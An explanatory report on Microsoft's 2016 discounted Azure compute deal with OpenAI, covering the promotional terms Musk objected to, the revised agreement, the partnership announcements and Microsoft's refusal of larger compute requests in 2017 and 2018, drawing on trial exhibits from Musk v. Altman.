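# Microsoft's 2016 discounted Azure compute offer to OpenAI and Elon Musk's objection

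## What Microsoft offered in 2016 and what it was worth

In September 2016 Microsoft offered three years of cloud computing to OpenAI, then a nine-month-old nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory. The computing had a list price, before any discount, of $60 million. OpenAI would pay $10 million and help promote Microsoft's products. Elon Musk, who co-chaired OpenAI with Sam Altman, objected to the promotion, and Microsoft dropped it. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a partnership that November. Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, and Microsoft later invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, then added Microsoft as a defendant. The emails about the 2016 offer became public as exhibits in that suit.

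### OpenAI before the offer

Musk, Altman and a group of researchers launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity. They worried most about competition from Google, which owned the AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk wanted the launch announcement to cite a $1 billion funding commitment because he thought a smaller figure would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He told his co-founder Greg Brockman that he would cover whatever other donors did not.

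Some of that money would have to go on compute (processing time on computers). OpenAI mainly needed graphics processors (GPUs), chips that train neural networks much faster than ordinary processors do. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows how the founders' sense of their needs grew. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founding scientists, told Musk that the field lacked key ideas. Massive clusters of machines were well worth getting, he wrote, but they mattered less than top people. By June 2017 he was asking for ten times as many GPUs within two months, and in July he wanted to go from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. Microsoft's offer came between the 2016 and 2017 messages. Access to GPUs already limited what OpenAI could try, and Altman reported that his team wanted more certainty about capacity, but Sutskever did not yet see hardware as the limit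 on research.

OpenAI already had a cloud supplier, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which its launch announcement listed among the donors. AWS was the largest cloud computing business, and Microsoft's Azure was trying to catch up with it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, noticed at once and asked his staff on 12 December 2015, "Did we get called to participate?" The Seattle technology news site GeekWire found the message among court filings in January 2026. Nadella added that AWS seemed to have "sneaked in there", and wondered how a laboratory could be truly open if it was tied to Amazon's cloud alone.

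According to an internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016, OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing from Amazon for $10 million in committed funds, and the contract was due for renewal in September. Microsoft was therefore bidding against an 80% discount.

In late August Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and asked whether Musk minded a switch from Amazon. Musk preferred Nadella to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, so on balance he preferred Microsoft, though he added, "I hate their marketing dept". When he asked what had gone wrong with Amazon, Altman said it had become difficult over its terms and conditions, "especially on marketing commits", and that its service was not that good technically anyway. Altman was therefore leaving Amazon partly because of the publicity it wanted in return, three weeks before Musk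 saw Microsoft's terms.

Accounts differ on who made the first approach, but the better supported one is GeekWire's, that Nadella reached out to Altman. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* instead credits a personal call from Musk to Nadella with securing discounted computing, and PC Gamer's later *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* conflates that call with the 2016 discount. The story comes from a filing by Musk's own lawyers, who date the call to 2017 and describe it as a request for "additional discounted compute" for a project to play the video game Dota 2. GeekWire also places the call in 2017, in June. A deal already existed by then, so the call cannot have started it. Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city* similarly connects Microsoft's support in 2016 with a thank-you email from Musk that Nadella showed the jury in 2026. According to the lawyers'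 filing, Musk wrote that email in August 2017, in reply to Nadella's congratulations on a Dota victory.

### The term sheet of 16 September 2016

Altman sent Musk the proposed terms on the afternoon of 16 September. His covering note mentioned the price and the chance to give Microsoft "input from us on what they deploy in the cloud". The term sheet below it, a summary of proposed terms written before a contract, bound the two sides only to confidentiality. That obligation came from an agreement dated 17 March 2016, so the two organisations had been talking for at least six months. Microsoft would draft the contract. The proposed signing date was 19 September, and the three-year deal would start the same day.

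Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing at list price, including GPUs, and OpenAI would pay $10 million over three years. If OpenAI used less than $10 million worth, it would owe the difference at the end. These terms made the deal a purchase with a minimum spend, although Altman had called it a donation in August.

Microsoft offered OpenAI an immediate share of a preview cluster in its South Central US region, followed by access to clusters of K80s, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, as these went live in the last quarter of 2016, "with the intention of more capacity" early in 2017. The two sides would plan a gradual build-up over at least 30 days, and Microsoft would choose where the machines were located. These terms didn't specify a number of GPUs, which made them loose for a team that wanted certainty about capacity.

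**Availability.** Where OpenAI ran two or more virtual machines in one "availability set", Microsoft guaranteed that it could reach at least one of them 99.95% of the time. Azure spreads the machines in a set across separate hardware so that a single fault cannot stop them all. The guarantee allowed a little over four hours of failure a year. It covered only machines that OpenAI already had, so OpenAI could not use it to demand more.

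OpenAI would evaluate and suggest improvements to three Microsoft products: CNTK, Microsoft's deep learning software; Azure Batch, which runs large numbers of computing jobs; and HDInsight, which processes very large data sets. OpenAI would also work with Microsoft to "evangelize" the three to researchers and developers, and would "evangelize Microsoft Azure as their preferred public cloud provider". OpenAI would adopt the products "at their sole discretion, and as it makes sense for their research".

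That qualification covered use but not promotion. If OpenAI's researchers had tested CNTK, found it no help and used something else, OpenAI would still have been committed to recommending CNTK to others. The clause also appeared among the engineering terms, between the availability promise and the build-up plan, where a reader looking for publicity duties might have missed it.

The marketing terms themselves were more conventional. Altman and Nadella would announce the partnership at Ignite, a Microsoft conference, and the two organisations would issue a joint press release, blog posts and videos. They would also jointly promote deep learning on Azure "as agreed upon by both parties", which gave OpenAI a say over the details that it did not have under the product clause. Joint publicity was a business goal for both sides. Microsoft also wanted to speed up deep learning on Azure and attract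 a new audience of developers, while OpenAI also wanted the discount.

### The value of the discount

Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount of 83% from the list price. Microsoft's internal emails from 2017, which became public at the trial in May 2026, give a slightly lower figure. PC Gamer reports from them that OpenAI paid $0.24 for an hour on one GPU, against a list price of $1.15, a discount of 79%.

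The gap changes the total. At 24 cents an hour, $10 million buys about 42 million GPU-hours, which would cost $48 million at list price, not $60 million. The two figures probably cover different things. The $60 million was for Azure computing in general, and OpenAI also used CPUs heavily. By June 2017, each of its Dota experiments took more than a thousand CPU cores. Microsoft may have discounted CPUs by a different percentage. If OpenAI had spent the whole allowance on GPUs, it could have run roughly 1,600 to 2,000 of them continuously for three years.

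The best evidence of what the deal cost Microsoft is a 2017 email from Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive who dealt with Altman. Tanzer reminded his colleagues that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of Azure services, and that Microsoft had projected a loss of $15 million over three years. If "loss" means cost minus payment, Microsoft expected to spend about $25 million to provide the services, or 42% of their list price. This is an inference, since Tanzer gave no breakdown, and the cost depends on whether Microsoft's accountants counted only direct costs, such as machines and electricity, or added a share of general overheads.

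On this reading, $15 million of the $50 million discount would be an actual loss to Microsoft. The other $35 million was profit it would have made only if OpenAI had paid full list price, which OpenAI was never going to do while it was paying Amazon a fifth of list price.

The list price can exceed the cost by this much because a cloud company buys its buildings, chips and networks before the customers arrive. The price has to recover that spending from the hours the company sells, cover idle machines, sales and support, and leave a profit. Once the machines are in place, an hour on a GPU that nobody else wants costs the company little more than the electricity. In-kind support, a gift of goods or services in place of money, therefore looks largest when valued at the list price and smallest when valued at the extra money the giver had to spend.

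Microsoft's costs depended on the kind of computing hours OpenAI received. Altman told Musk that OpenAI had at first wanted only a donation of spare cycles, processing time that would otherwise go unused, but that his team had then asked for more reliable access. Reliable access costs more to provide because a company cannot sell machines to others while holding them ready for one customer. That may be why Microsoft expected a real loss. Its projection also assumed a rate of use that OpenAI soon exceeded. Tanzer estimated that OpenAI would use up its three-year allowance in half that time.

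Nadella testified in May 2026 that the early relationship was a loss leader, with Microsoft discounting its services in the hope of a marketing benefit, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The August 2016 slide deck supports his account, presenting OpenAI as a high-profile customer to win for Azure and citing a "halo effect" for the launch of Azure's GPU service. The $15 million loss was in effect a marketing budget. Windows Central's report on Nadella's testimony links the same loss to ChatGPT, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and Tanzer's email ties the figure to the 2016 deal.

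For OpenAI, the sensible comparison is with Amazon. Both companies asked for $10 million, but Amazon had given $50 million of computing for it and Microsoft offered $60 million. If Amazon would have renewed on the same terms, switching gained OpenAI $10 million of computing at list price, a fifth more than it had. This assumes that the contracts were equally long and that the list prices bought similar machines, and Altman thought Amazon's service was the weaker of the two. Compared with having no sponsor, the offer was worth far more, but still less than the $50 million discount, because OpenAI could not have spent $60 million on computing.

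On 20 September Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, wrote that Microsoft would now do the agreement "for a full $50m", without the promotion. He most likely meant the size of the discount, $60 million less OpenAI's $10 million payment, as Altman had in August. GeekWire's first report on the thread, in 2024, took the figure to be what OpenAI would pay. But Tanzer's email puts OpenAI's payment at $10 million under the deal the two sides made, and Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) gives the same price from the same trial exhibit.

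### Where the documents come from

The evidence came out in three main batches. Musk's lawyers attached the September 2016 thread, with the term sheet, to the amended complaint they filed in November 2024. A larger release in January 2026 added Nadella's December 2015 message, the slide deck and the August exchange between Altman and Musk; GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents for its account. The Microsoft emails with the GPU prices and the projected loss followed in May 2026, during the trial. The jury found for OpenAI that month because Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, so its verdict did not settle what anyone meant in 2016.

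Much of this record became public because it helped one side. GeekWire describes the January filings as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI has also published a selection, including Sutskever's emails about compute, to support its argument that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. The messages are genuine, but a missing reply or telephone call could change how one of them reads. When Microsoft's emails about a later request from OpenAI first appeared in January, the cost estimates were redacted, and they became public only through the trial.

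## The positions of Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft on the promotional conditions

When Altman described the offer in August, before Musk had seen any terms, Musk agreed to it "only if they don't use it in marketing", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*. He asked for the exact wording, because gifts were only as good as their terms, and added that if Microsoft wanted credit, it could point people to a plain blog post of thanks on OpenAI's website. Altman forwarded the term sheet three weeks later. It asked OpenAI to recommend Microsoft's products and join in publicity, so he had good reason to expect Musk to object, but his covering note did not mention these promotional conditions.

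### The exchange on 16 September

Altman sent the terms at 2:37 p.m. Musk replied 33 minutes later that they made him "feel nauseous" and were exactly what he would expect from Microsoft. He pasted in the clause that had offended him, about "evangelizing" Azure and the three other products, but not the separate marketing section.

Under Musk's counterproposal, Microsoft could donate spare computing time and people could know about it, but OpenAI would sign no contract and would not agree to "evangelize". Either side could end the arrangement at any time.

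At 3:33 p.m. Altman replied that he had felt the same when he read that section, and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. The published emails do not show when Microsoft agreed. If it agreed before Altman forwarded the terms at 2:37, he knew they were out of date and did not say so. If it agreed after Musk complained, Altman obtained the change within 23 minutes. The emails contain only Altman's own statement that he had objected independently, though this is consistent with the fact that he had just left Amazon partly over marketing commitments.

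Altman also said there was a contract because "the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". Musk still said they should do it "low key", with no certainty either way and no contract. At 6:45 p.m. Altman agreed and said he would see how much money he could get on that basis.

### Why Musk objected

Musk's emails are mostly about how OpenAI would look. He objected to promoting Microsoft and to being bound to it, but he was content for OpenAI to use Microsoft's computers and to let people know it did. He did not write that the clause would mislead other researchers, distort OpenAI's work or give Microsoft control of it. GeekWire, reporting on the thread in 2024, described him as trying to keep OpenAI from becoming too cozy with Microsoft, which goes further than the emails do.

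The argument that paid praise would damage OpenAI's credibility is an inference, but the founders' earlier messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* support it. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", which he thought was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk approved the draft announcement subject to "adjustments for neutrality", because it leaned too heavily on Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran. Two days earlier he had insisted that Y Combinator should support OpenAI without making it sound like a subsidiary. In April 2016 he drafted a comment for *The New York Times* saying that the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company from controlling AI, and citing a Microsoft chatbot as an example of AI going wrong.

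On this view, OpenAI's advice about software was useful to other researchers only if they believed that OpenAI had tested the software and liked it. If OpenAI had to praise the software whatever the tests showed, researchers could learn nothing from the praise. Announcing the partnership would not have solved this problem, because the term sheet was confidential. Researchers would have known that Microsoft was a sponsor, but not that OpenAI had promised to recommend particular products.

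OpenAI also relied on its reputation to hire. In February 2016 Brockman reported that one recruit had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock. People who took such a pay cut presumably did so partly because they believed in the organisation, and fewer would have done so if it had looked like part of Microsoft's marketing.

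The weakness in this argument is that the discount itself gave OpenAI a reason to favor Microsoft. The compute was worth $50 million at list price over three years, or about $17 million a year, more than the roughly $13 million in total revenue on OpenAI's 2016 tax return. A laboratory will want to keep a sponsor that large happy, whatever the contract requires. Musk's own proposal had the same problem. Public thanks would at least have given researchers a reason to treat OpenAI's opinion of Azure with caution, which the confidential clause would not have done.

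After Musk asked Nadella for far more computing in June 2017, he told colleagues that the project would be "a major opportunity for Microsoft to promote Azure", according to court filings reported by GeekWire. This is partly compatible with his 2016 objection. Microsoft would be stating a fact about its own product if it advertised that OpenAI's system runs on Azure, whereas OpenAI would be selling its endorsement if it recommended Azure in return for a discount. But in 2016 Musk had also wanted to keep the deal out of Microsoft's marketing, so by 2017 he seems to have been more willing to offer publicity in exchange for computing.

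### OpenAI's need for certainty

Altman did not say how the research team planned to use guaranteed capacity, but Sutskever's later updates to Musk explain why it would matter. In June 2017 he wrote that a laboratory can use its computers to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments at once, and that 95% of progress came from the big ones. Researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs in a single experiment. In July he added that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. The team may have been planning smaller runs in September 2016, but donated time would present the same difficulty for those.

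Spare computing time suits small experiments because researchers can rerun them if the supplier takes a machine back. A big experiment needs hundreds of machines at once for a week or more. If, for illustration, the supplier had a 5% chance of reclaiming its machines on any given day, a one-day experiment would finish without interruption 95% of the time, but a ten-day experiment only 60% of the time. Researchers can save their progress and resume later, but they need an equally large cluster to do so. Spare capacity is whatever paying customers leave unused, so researchers can't plan a year of work around it.

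Musk's terms therefore made OpenAI more independent but made planning harder. OpenAI could leave if it disliked a request from Microsoft, but Microsoft could also withdraw in the middle of a training run. The freedom to leave was also useful only if OpenAI had another supplier, and Altman had just fallen out with Amazon. A laboratory that could lose its computers at any time might be more anxious to please its supplier than one with a three-year guarantee.

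Musk rejected the contract along with the promotion, but a contract could have guaranteed the machines and fixed the price without including promotion. It could also have let either side leave on 90 days' notice, which is ample time to finish a ten-day run. The credibility argument is a good reason to refuse only the promotion, and Musk gave no other argument against a contract in his emails.

### What Microsoft wanted for the discount

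Microsoft gave its reasons in the August 2016 slide deck, "OpenAI on Azure Big Compute". It hoped to gain a prominent customer, a "halo effect", "thought leadership" in AI and a "net-new audience" of developers and startups. These benefits all depended on people hearing about the deal. Developers who already used Amazon's cloud had little reason to try Azure on Microsoft's word alone, but they might try it if a respected laboratory had switched.

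If OpenAI had used Azure without promoting it, Microsoft would have gained little beyond a customer paying a sixth of the list price. Nadella's testimony about a loss leader implies that Microsoft expected promotion in return for the discount. On this reading, Musk was asking Microsoft to give up that benefit on a deal it already expected to lose money on. Microsoft was accountable to its shareholders and had no obligation to subsidise a nonprofit.

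That is a fair case for some publicity, but a weaker one for the clause Musk pasted into his email. Microsoft's deck described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and OpenAI's good opinion was worth having largely for that reason. An endorsement would have lost its value once people learned that Microsoft had bought it. OpenAI's move from Amazon was already a recommendation of sorts, even without the clause. The doubt Nadella had raised in 2015 about OpenAI's ties to Amazon applied equally to a laboratory obliged to call Azure its preferred provider.

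Microsoft may have planned a milder condition in August. In its January 2026 ruling, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the court cited the August deck and wrote that Microsoft gave the discount "in exchange for being named as a sponsor". Musk did not object to this, since he was willing for people to know about the donation. Because the deck predates both the term sheet and its revision, the court's sentence is good evidence of Microsoft's plan but not of the final terms.

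Microsoft wrote none of the emails in the September thread. The only contemporary evidence of how readily it dropped the clause is what Altman and Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, told Musk.

### The revised terms

On the evening of 20 September, a day after the proposed signing date, Teller wrote to Musk that Microsoft would now accept a "good faith effort at OpenAI's sole discretion", that either side could end the agreement at any time, and that OpenAI would have no duty to promote anything. Only the phrase about good faith is in quotation marks in his message, and it probably comes from Microsoft's new draft. The Verge's *Inside Elon Musk’s messy breakup with OpenAI* (2024) attributes the message to Altman, but both the published transcript and GeekWire name Teller. The assurance that OpenAI will not look like "lame Microsoft marketing pawns" therefore comes from an aide telling his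 employer, Musk, that Musk has got what he wanted, rather than from Altman.

| | Term sheet, 16 September | Musk's counterproposal | Terms Teller reported, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion by OpenAI | Recommend Azure and three other products | None | None |
| Publicity | Joint announcement, press release, blog posts and videos | People may know of the donation | Not mentioned |
| Commitment | Three-year contract | No contract | An agreement that either side can end at any time |
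| Computing | $60 million at list price for $10 million | Donated spare time | "A full $50m" |

Teller did not say what the good faith effort was for, but it was most likely for testing Microsoft's products and giving feedback on them. OpenAI already had discretion over whether to adopt the products, and the new wording seems to have extended that discretion to testing and feedback. OpenAI would have to make an honest attempt, but it would decide how much to do. Microsoft could almost never have proved a breach, so its practical remedy was to leave the agreement.

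The right to leave at any time also meant that, at least on paper, the research team could no longer be certain the agreement would last. It made the minimum payment unclear too, because Teller did not say what OpenAI would owe if one side left early.

Musk answered about four hours later that this was fine "if they don't use this in active messaging". He did not define the phrase, but his August email suggests that he would accept a note of thanks on OpenAI's own site and did not want Microsoft to base a campaign on the deal. Teller's list had covered only what OpenAI would say about Microsoft, so this restriction on what Microsoft could say was new. The thread ends there, and there is no sign that anyone passed the condition on before the two organisations announced their partnership in November.

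Musk's 2024 amended complaint accused Microsoft of selling or giving away computing to OpenAI in order to injure competitors, although Musk had approved an earlier discount of that kind. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told The Verge that Musk's emails "continue to speak for themselves" and did not discuss the clause. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella argued at the trial that Musk had at first welcomed the partnership. The email thread supports Nadella on the computing but not on the publicity.

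### What "a full $50m" meant

GeekWire read Teller's figure as a new price of $50 million for OpenAI to pay, and the wording allows this. Doing a deal "for" a sum usually means paying it, and Musk could have been approving a large bill when he replied that not seeming like Microsoft's mouthpiece would be worth far more than $50 million. On this reading, Microsoft would have charged $40 million for giving up the promotion.

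The rest of the evidence is against this interpretation. Altman had left the conversation on 16 September to see how much money he could get without a contract, and "a full $50m" reads naturally as the answer, meaning all of the donation he had described in August. Musk's reply makes just as much sense if he meant he would have given up a larger discount than this to avoid the association.

The arithmetic also suggests that the price was not $50 million. That would have been almost $17 million a year, more than the $15.4 million that Musk, one of OpenAI's largest donors, gave in all of 2016, and he is unlikely to have approved it in two sentences after midnight. The discount would have been only 17%, when Amazon had been giving 80%, so OpenAI would have had no reason to switch. OpenAI would also have paid about 96 cents per GPU-hour, four times the 24 cents it actually paid.

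Microsoft most likely gave up the promotion without raising the price or reducing the computing. Tanzer's 2017 email still gives the deal as $60 million of services, and "full" would be an odd word for a reduced amount. Microsoft might instead have cut the computing from $60 million to $50 million and left OpenAI's payment at $10 million. That would work out at 23 cents an hour, closer to the actual price than the 19 cents implied by the original terms, but the hourly rate is weaker evidence than the email because it covered only GPUs.

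The signed contract would settle the matter, but it does not appear to be public. The Verge's list of trial exhibits, which runs to 1 May 2026, includes no Microsoft contract from 2016. One evidently existed, because in a 2017 email quoted by PC Gamer, the Microsoft executive Jason Zander compared the cost of a new request from OpenAI with "the current contract". Musk had wanted no contract at all, so he did not get his wish. It is still unknown whether the contract included the right to leave at any time or any limit on Microsoft's publicity.

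## What dropping the promotional conditions changed

OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership on 15 November 2016, eight weeks after Musk approved the revised terms. OpenAI's statement was fairly restrained, but Microsoft's was not. Microsoft attributed to OpenAI a view of Microsoft's products that OpenAI had not expressed in its own post.

### The announcements of November 2016

Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016), in *OpenAI and Microsoft*, wrote that OpenAI would run most of its large experiments on Azure, which would become its "primary cloud platform" for deep learning. Azure had impressed them because it offered K80 GPUs joined by InfiniBand, a fast network that lets many machines work on one experiment. They looked forward to Microsoft's next generation of GPUs and promised feedback on Azure. They did not name CNTK, Azure Batch or HDInsight, the three products OpenAI had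 been asked to recommend in the September term sheet.

Microsoft's *Advancing our ambition to democratize artificial intelligence*, published the same day, said that OpenAI had chosen Azure partly for Azure Batch and the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit, the new name for CNTK. It opened with a photograph of Altman next to Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research. Microsoft also included two videos and advertised new products, including the N-Series, a line of GPU machines due on general sale in December, with OpenAI as an early adopter.

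Microsoft's Azure blog listed OpenAI among the organisations already using the N-Series and referred readers to Shum and Altman for why OpenAI had chosen Azure. Microsoft's video page *Hear about the future of AI* repeated the claim about Azure Batch and CNTK, and that week another Microsoft blog repeated Shum's remarks about the partnership.

| Term sheet, September 2016 | What OpenAI published | What Microsoft published |
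|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promotes Azure as its preferred public cloud | Azure is its "primary" cloud, with praise for the hardware | OpenAI "chose" Azure as its primary cloud |
| OpenAI recommends CNTK and Azure Batch | Nothing | Both were among OpenAI's reasons for choosing Azure |
| OpenAI recommends HDInsight | Nothing | Nothing by name |
| OpenAI gives feedback on the three products | A promise of feedback on Azure in general | Nothing |
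| Altman and Nadella announce the deal at Ignite | A blog post | A blog post with a photograph of Altman and Shum |
| Joint press release, blog posts and videos | A blog post | Blog posts and videos |

Microsoft's claim that CNTK helped draw OpenAI to Azure is doubtful. In August, Altman had told Musk that he was leaving Amazon over its terms and weaker service. In the September term sheet, Microsoft asked OpenAI to evaluate CNTK, which suggests that OpenAI's researchers had not yet done so. Brockman and his co-authors mentioned only hardware as an attraction. A developer who read Microsoft's post would still have thought that OpenAI rated CNTK highly, and the dropped clause was meant to have much the same effect. But a reader of the post could see that the claim came from the company selling the product.

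OpenAI's own wording was more defensible. It used "primary," which only described where OpenAI ran its experiments, instead of "preferred," which would have been a recommendation. The praise for the hardware went further, but it was specific enough for another laboratory to check. Both companies left out that OpenAI was paying about a sixth of list price, which a researcher choosing between clouds at full price would have wanted to know. Dropping the clause allowed OpenAI to say nothing about CNTK, but it did not make the discount public.

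### Whether Microsoft met Musk's condition

Musk had accepted the revised deal provided that Microsoft did not use it in "active messaging". He had offered only to let the donation be known. Microsoft ran a campaign with a photograph, videos and several blog posts timed to a product launch, which is active messaging in any ordinary sense of the phrase. It also listed OpenAI's co-founders as Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. The other three are in alphabetical order, so Microsoft probably put Musk first on purpose because he was the most famous.

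Microsoft may not have broken any promise. The terms Teller reported removed a duty from OpenAI but put no limit on Microsoft, and a company can usually name its customers unless a contract forbids it. If Musk wanted Microsoft to stay quiet, OpenAI needed a clause requiring it, but Musk had asked for no contract at all.

OpenAI bears some of the responsibility. Altman posed for the photograph even though he had received Musk's August email, which allowed the deal only if Microsoft kept it out of its marketing. He may never have seen the "active messaging" condition, which Musk sent to Teller alone. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman also welcomed Microsoft as another organisation that believed in "democratizing access to AI", Microsoft's slogan for the launch. OpenAI had no known obligation to pose for the photograph or use the slogan, but it had reason to please a large sponsor.

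OpenAI was therefore still part of Microsoft's marketing, but it avoided having to recommend software it might not use, which was the worst part of the term sheet.

### Musk's own publicity for Azure

Musk phoned Nadella in June 2017 and asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, according to GeekWire. OpenAI wanted to train a system to beat the best players of the five-on-five game Dota 2. Musk wrote in an email that the project was an opportunity to promote Azure "relative to other cloud systems", and he told his colleagues there was a good chance Microsoft would agree.

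That August an OpenAI bot beat the professional player Danylo Ishutin in a one-against-one version of the game, in front of a crowd in Seattle. Nadella sent his congratulations, and Musk replied that he would make sure people knew about Microsoft's help. He then tweeted his "appreciation to Microsoft for use of their Azure cloud computing platform", adding that the bot had needed massive processing power (GeekWire, 2017). At least one technology site presented this as good for Microsoft's image, under the headline *Elon Musk just made Microsoft Azure 100% cooler by association* (2017).

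One could read these messages as a reversal by Musk. In 2016 the thought of OpenAI advertising Microsoft made him feel nauseous, but eleven months later he was advertising Azure himself to a far larger audience than OpenAI's. The timing also looks commercial, because OpenAI wanted a bigger discount that summer and Altman asked for it within weeks of the tweet.

The other reading is that Musk had never objected to thanking Microsoft. In August 2016 he had suggested a plain note of thanks on OpenAI's website, and the tweet was not very different from that. He sent it by choice, after Azure had done the job, and could have said nothing if the machines had failed. Under the term sheet, OpenAI would have promised praise before its researchers had tried the products.

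The second reading is right about the tweet, which stated a fact and didn't compare Azure with other clouds. It fits the June email less well, because Musk was counting on Microsoft to use OpenAI's work to sell Azure against its rivals. The email is consistent with his objecting to a contractual duty, but not with his objecting to being in Microsoft's marketing. The email went only to OpenAI colleagues, so it is not known whether he made the same sales pitch to Nadella.

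### The request for $300 million

Tanzer estimated that OpenAI had been using its allowance at twice the planned rate. That works out at about $3.3 million of computing a month at list price. At that pace, the three-year allowance would have run out between March and May 2018, depending on whether it began in September or November 2016.

Microsoft could have predicted that OpenAI would use up its allowance quickly. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman had announced that OpenAI would use "thousands to tens of thousands" of Azure's machines in the coming months. At the prices Microsoft later quoted internally, $60 million of compute at list price would have run 10,000 GPUs for only six or seven months. OpenAI has since said that its Dota work needed far more compute than it first expected. When Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs in June 2017, Musk replied that they should find the cheapest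 way to make sure compute was not a constraint. This demand had nothing to do with the promotional conditions, and OpenAI would have used up the allowance just as quickly if it had signed the original terms.

A few weeks after the August match, Altman wrote to Nadella proposing a "big partnership" on the full five-against-five game. It would need about $300 million of computing at list price, five times the 2016 deal. OpenAI could pay for some of it, he wrote, "but not that much". He offered to run the project jointly with Microsoft and predicted that the result would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI.

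Nadella passed the request to his cloud executives. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was at first inclined to agree, but would not "take a complete bath". In emails quoted by PC Gamer, he wrote that he still wanted to proceed if Microsoft broke even, or if the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense. He thought that attention from Altman and Musk would build momentum for Azure. GeekWire reports that he also thought such a large customer would push Microsoft to expand its fleet of machines and give the company more weight with suppliers.

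When the cost analysis came back a few days later, Zander told Nadella that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the current contract, which made it "a non-starter". This was ten times the $15 million loss Microsoft had projected on the 2016 deal. It was also half the list price of the new request, even before counting anything OpenAI paid, whereas the 2016 projection implied a cost of about 42% of list price. Microsoft may have expected to buy new machines for the project, since there would not have been enough spare ones.

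Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* also quotes Zander on what would have changed his mind: more than $500 million in extra revenue directly from the deal that Microsoft could not have gained more efficiently another way. If Microsoft kept about 30 cents of each extra dollar after costs, $500 million in sales would just cover a loss of $150 million. OpenAI's endorsements would have had to bring in a great many new customers to generate that much revenue.

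Musk's lawyers said in their filing, according to PC Gamer, that "Nadella agreed" to what Musk asked for by phone. But Musk wrote in an email after the call that Nadella had promised only to discuss it with his cloud team. Nadella may have approved something smaller for the one-on-one bot, which did run on Azure, but the $300 million request failed.

### The smaller request and the emails of January 2018

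After the refusal, Altman suggested a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property, and Microsoft would expand its sponsorship of the Dota research. Altman hoped Xbox could use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the Dota bot, to distinguish its games platform. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for the $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits that came with it.

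By January 2018, Tanzer had told Altman that he was struggling to find anyone inside Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Nadella then asked his senior executives what they thought. He had heard that Musk was telling people OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Nadella believed OpenAI was pushing AI harder than anyone inside Microsoft or among its customers, but Sherwood News reports that he could not tell what OpenAI was researching or how it would help Microsoft. He complained that Microsoft was only renting out discounted hardware, with "no real learning/feedback cycle back to our work".

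Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" that AGI was near. He thought Microsoft had gained little branding or marketing benefit from OpenAI so far, and that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning that it wanted only processing time, which any cloud company could sell it. Shum, who had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough, agreed that the arrangement made no financial sense.

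Eric Horvitz, another senior Microsoft scientist, disliked the theme of the research. He had talked to Brockman about a project to extend human abilities with AI, but sensed little interest. He suspected that the Dota work was meant to show how AI can "crush humans", in line with Musk's warnings about AI's dangers.

Several of them were still nervous about saying no. Tanzer had noticed OpenAI's people visiting "across the lake", where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott worried that OpenAI, which was quickly gaining credibility among AI researchers, would leave for Amazon "in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Microsoft, and then produce a major innovation that Amazon would share. He wrote that Microsoft should be convinced that OpenAI would create no intellectual property of unique value to its cloud supplier before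 walking away from the deal.

### Whether promotion would have secured more computing

Scott's complaint about branding is the best evidence that dropping the conditions had a downside for OpenAI. If OpenAI had spent 2017 recommending Azure and CNTK at conferences, he would have had less to complain about. Zander had also been willing to treat a moderate loss as a marketing expense, so Microsoft did value the publicity.

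OpenAI's promotion of Microsoft's products could not have been worth enough to save the $300 million request. Microsoft had accepted a projected loss of $15 million in 2016, when it expected that promotion. To justify a loss of $150 million by the same reasoning, the promotion would have had to be worth ten times as much, though OpenAI was only a year older.

The Xbox proposal is a fairer test because it was about the size of the original discount. If the credits were valued at list price and cost Microsoft about 42% of that, as projected in 2016, Microsoft would have lost between $15 million and $21 million. It had accepted a loss of about that size before, and someone might have agreed to sponsor this one if OpenAI had a record of promoting Azure energetically.

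Even so, the emails suggest that the dropped clause would not have been decisive. Scott considered almost exactly what it had asked for. He wrote that he would love OpenAI to be a "net promoter" of Microsoft and Azure, meaning a customer who recommends a company to others, but that he was not sure this alone was worth what OpenAI wanted. He was weighing future goodwill, which would have been worth more to Microsoft than praise already given.

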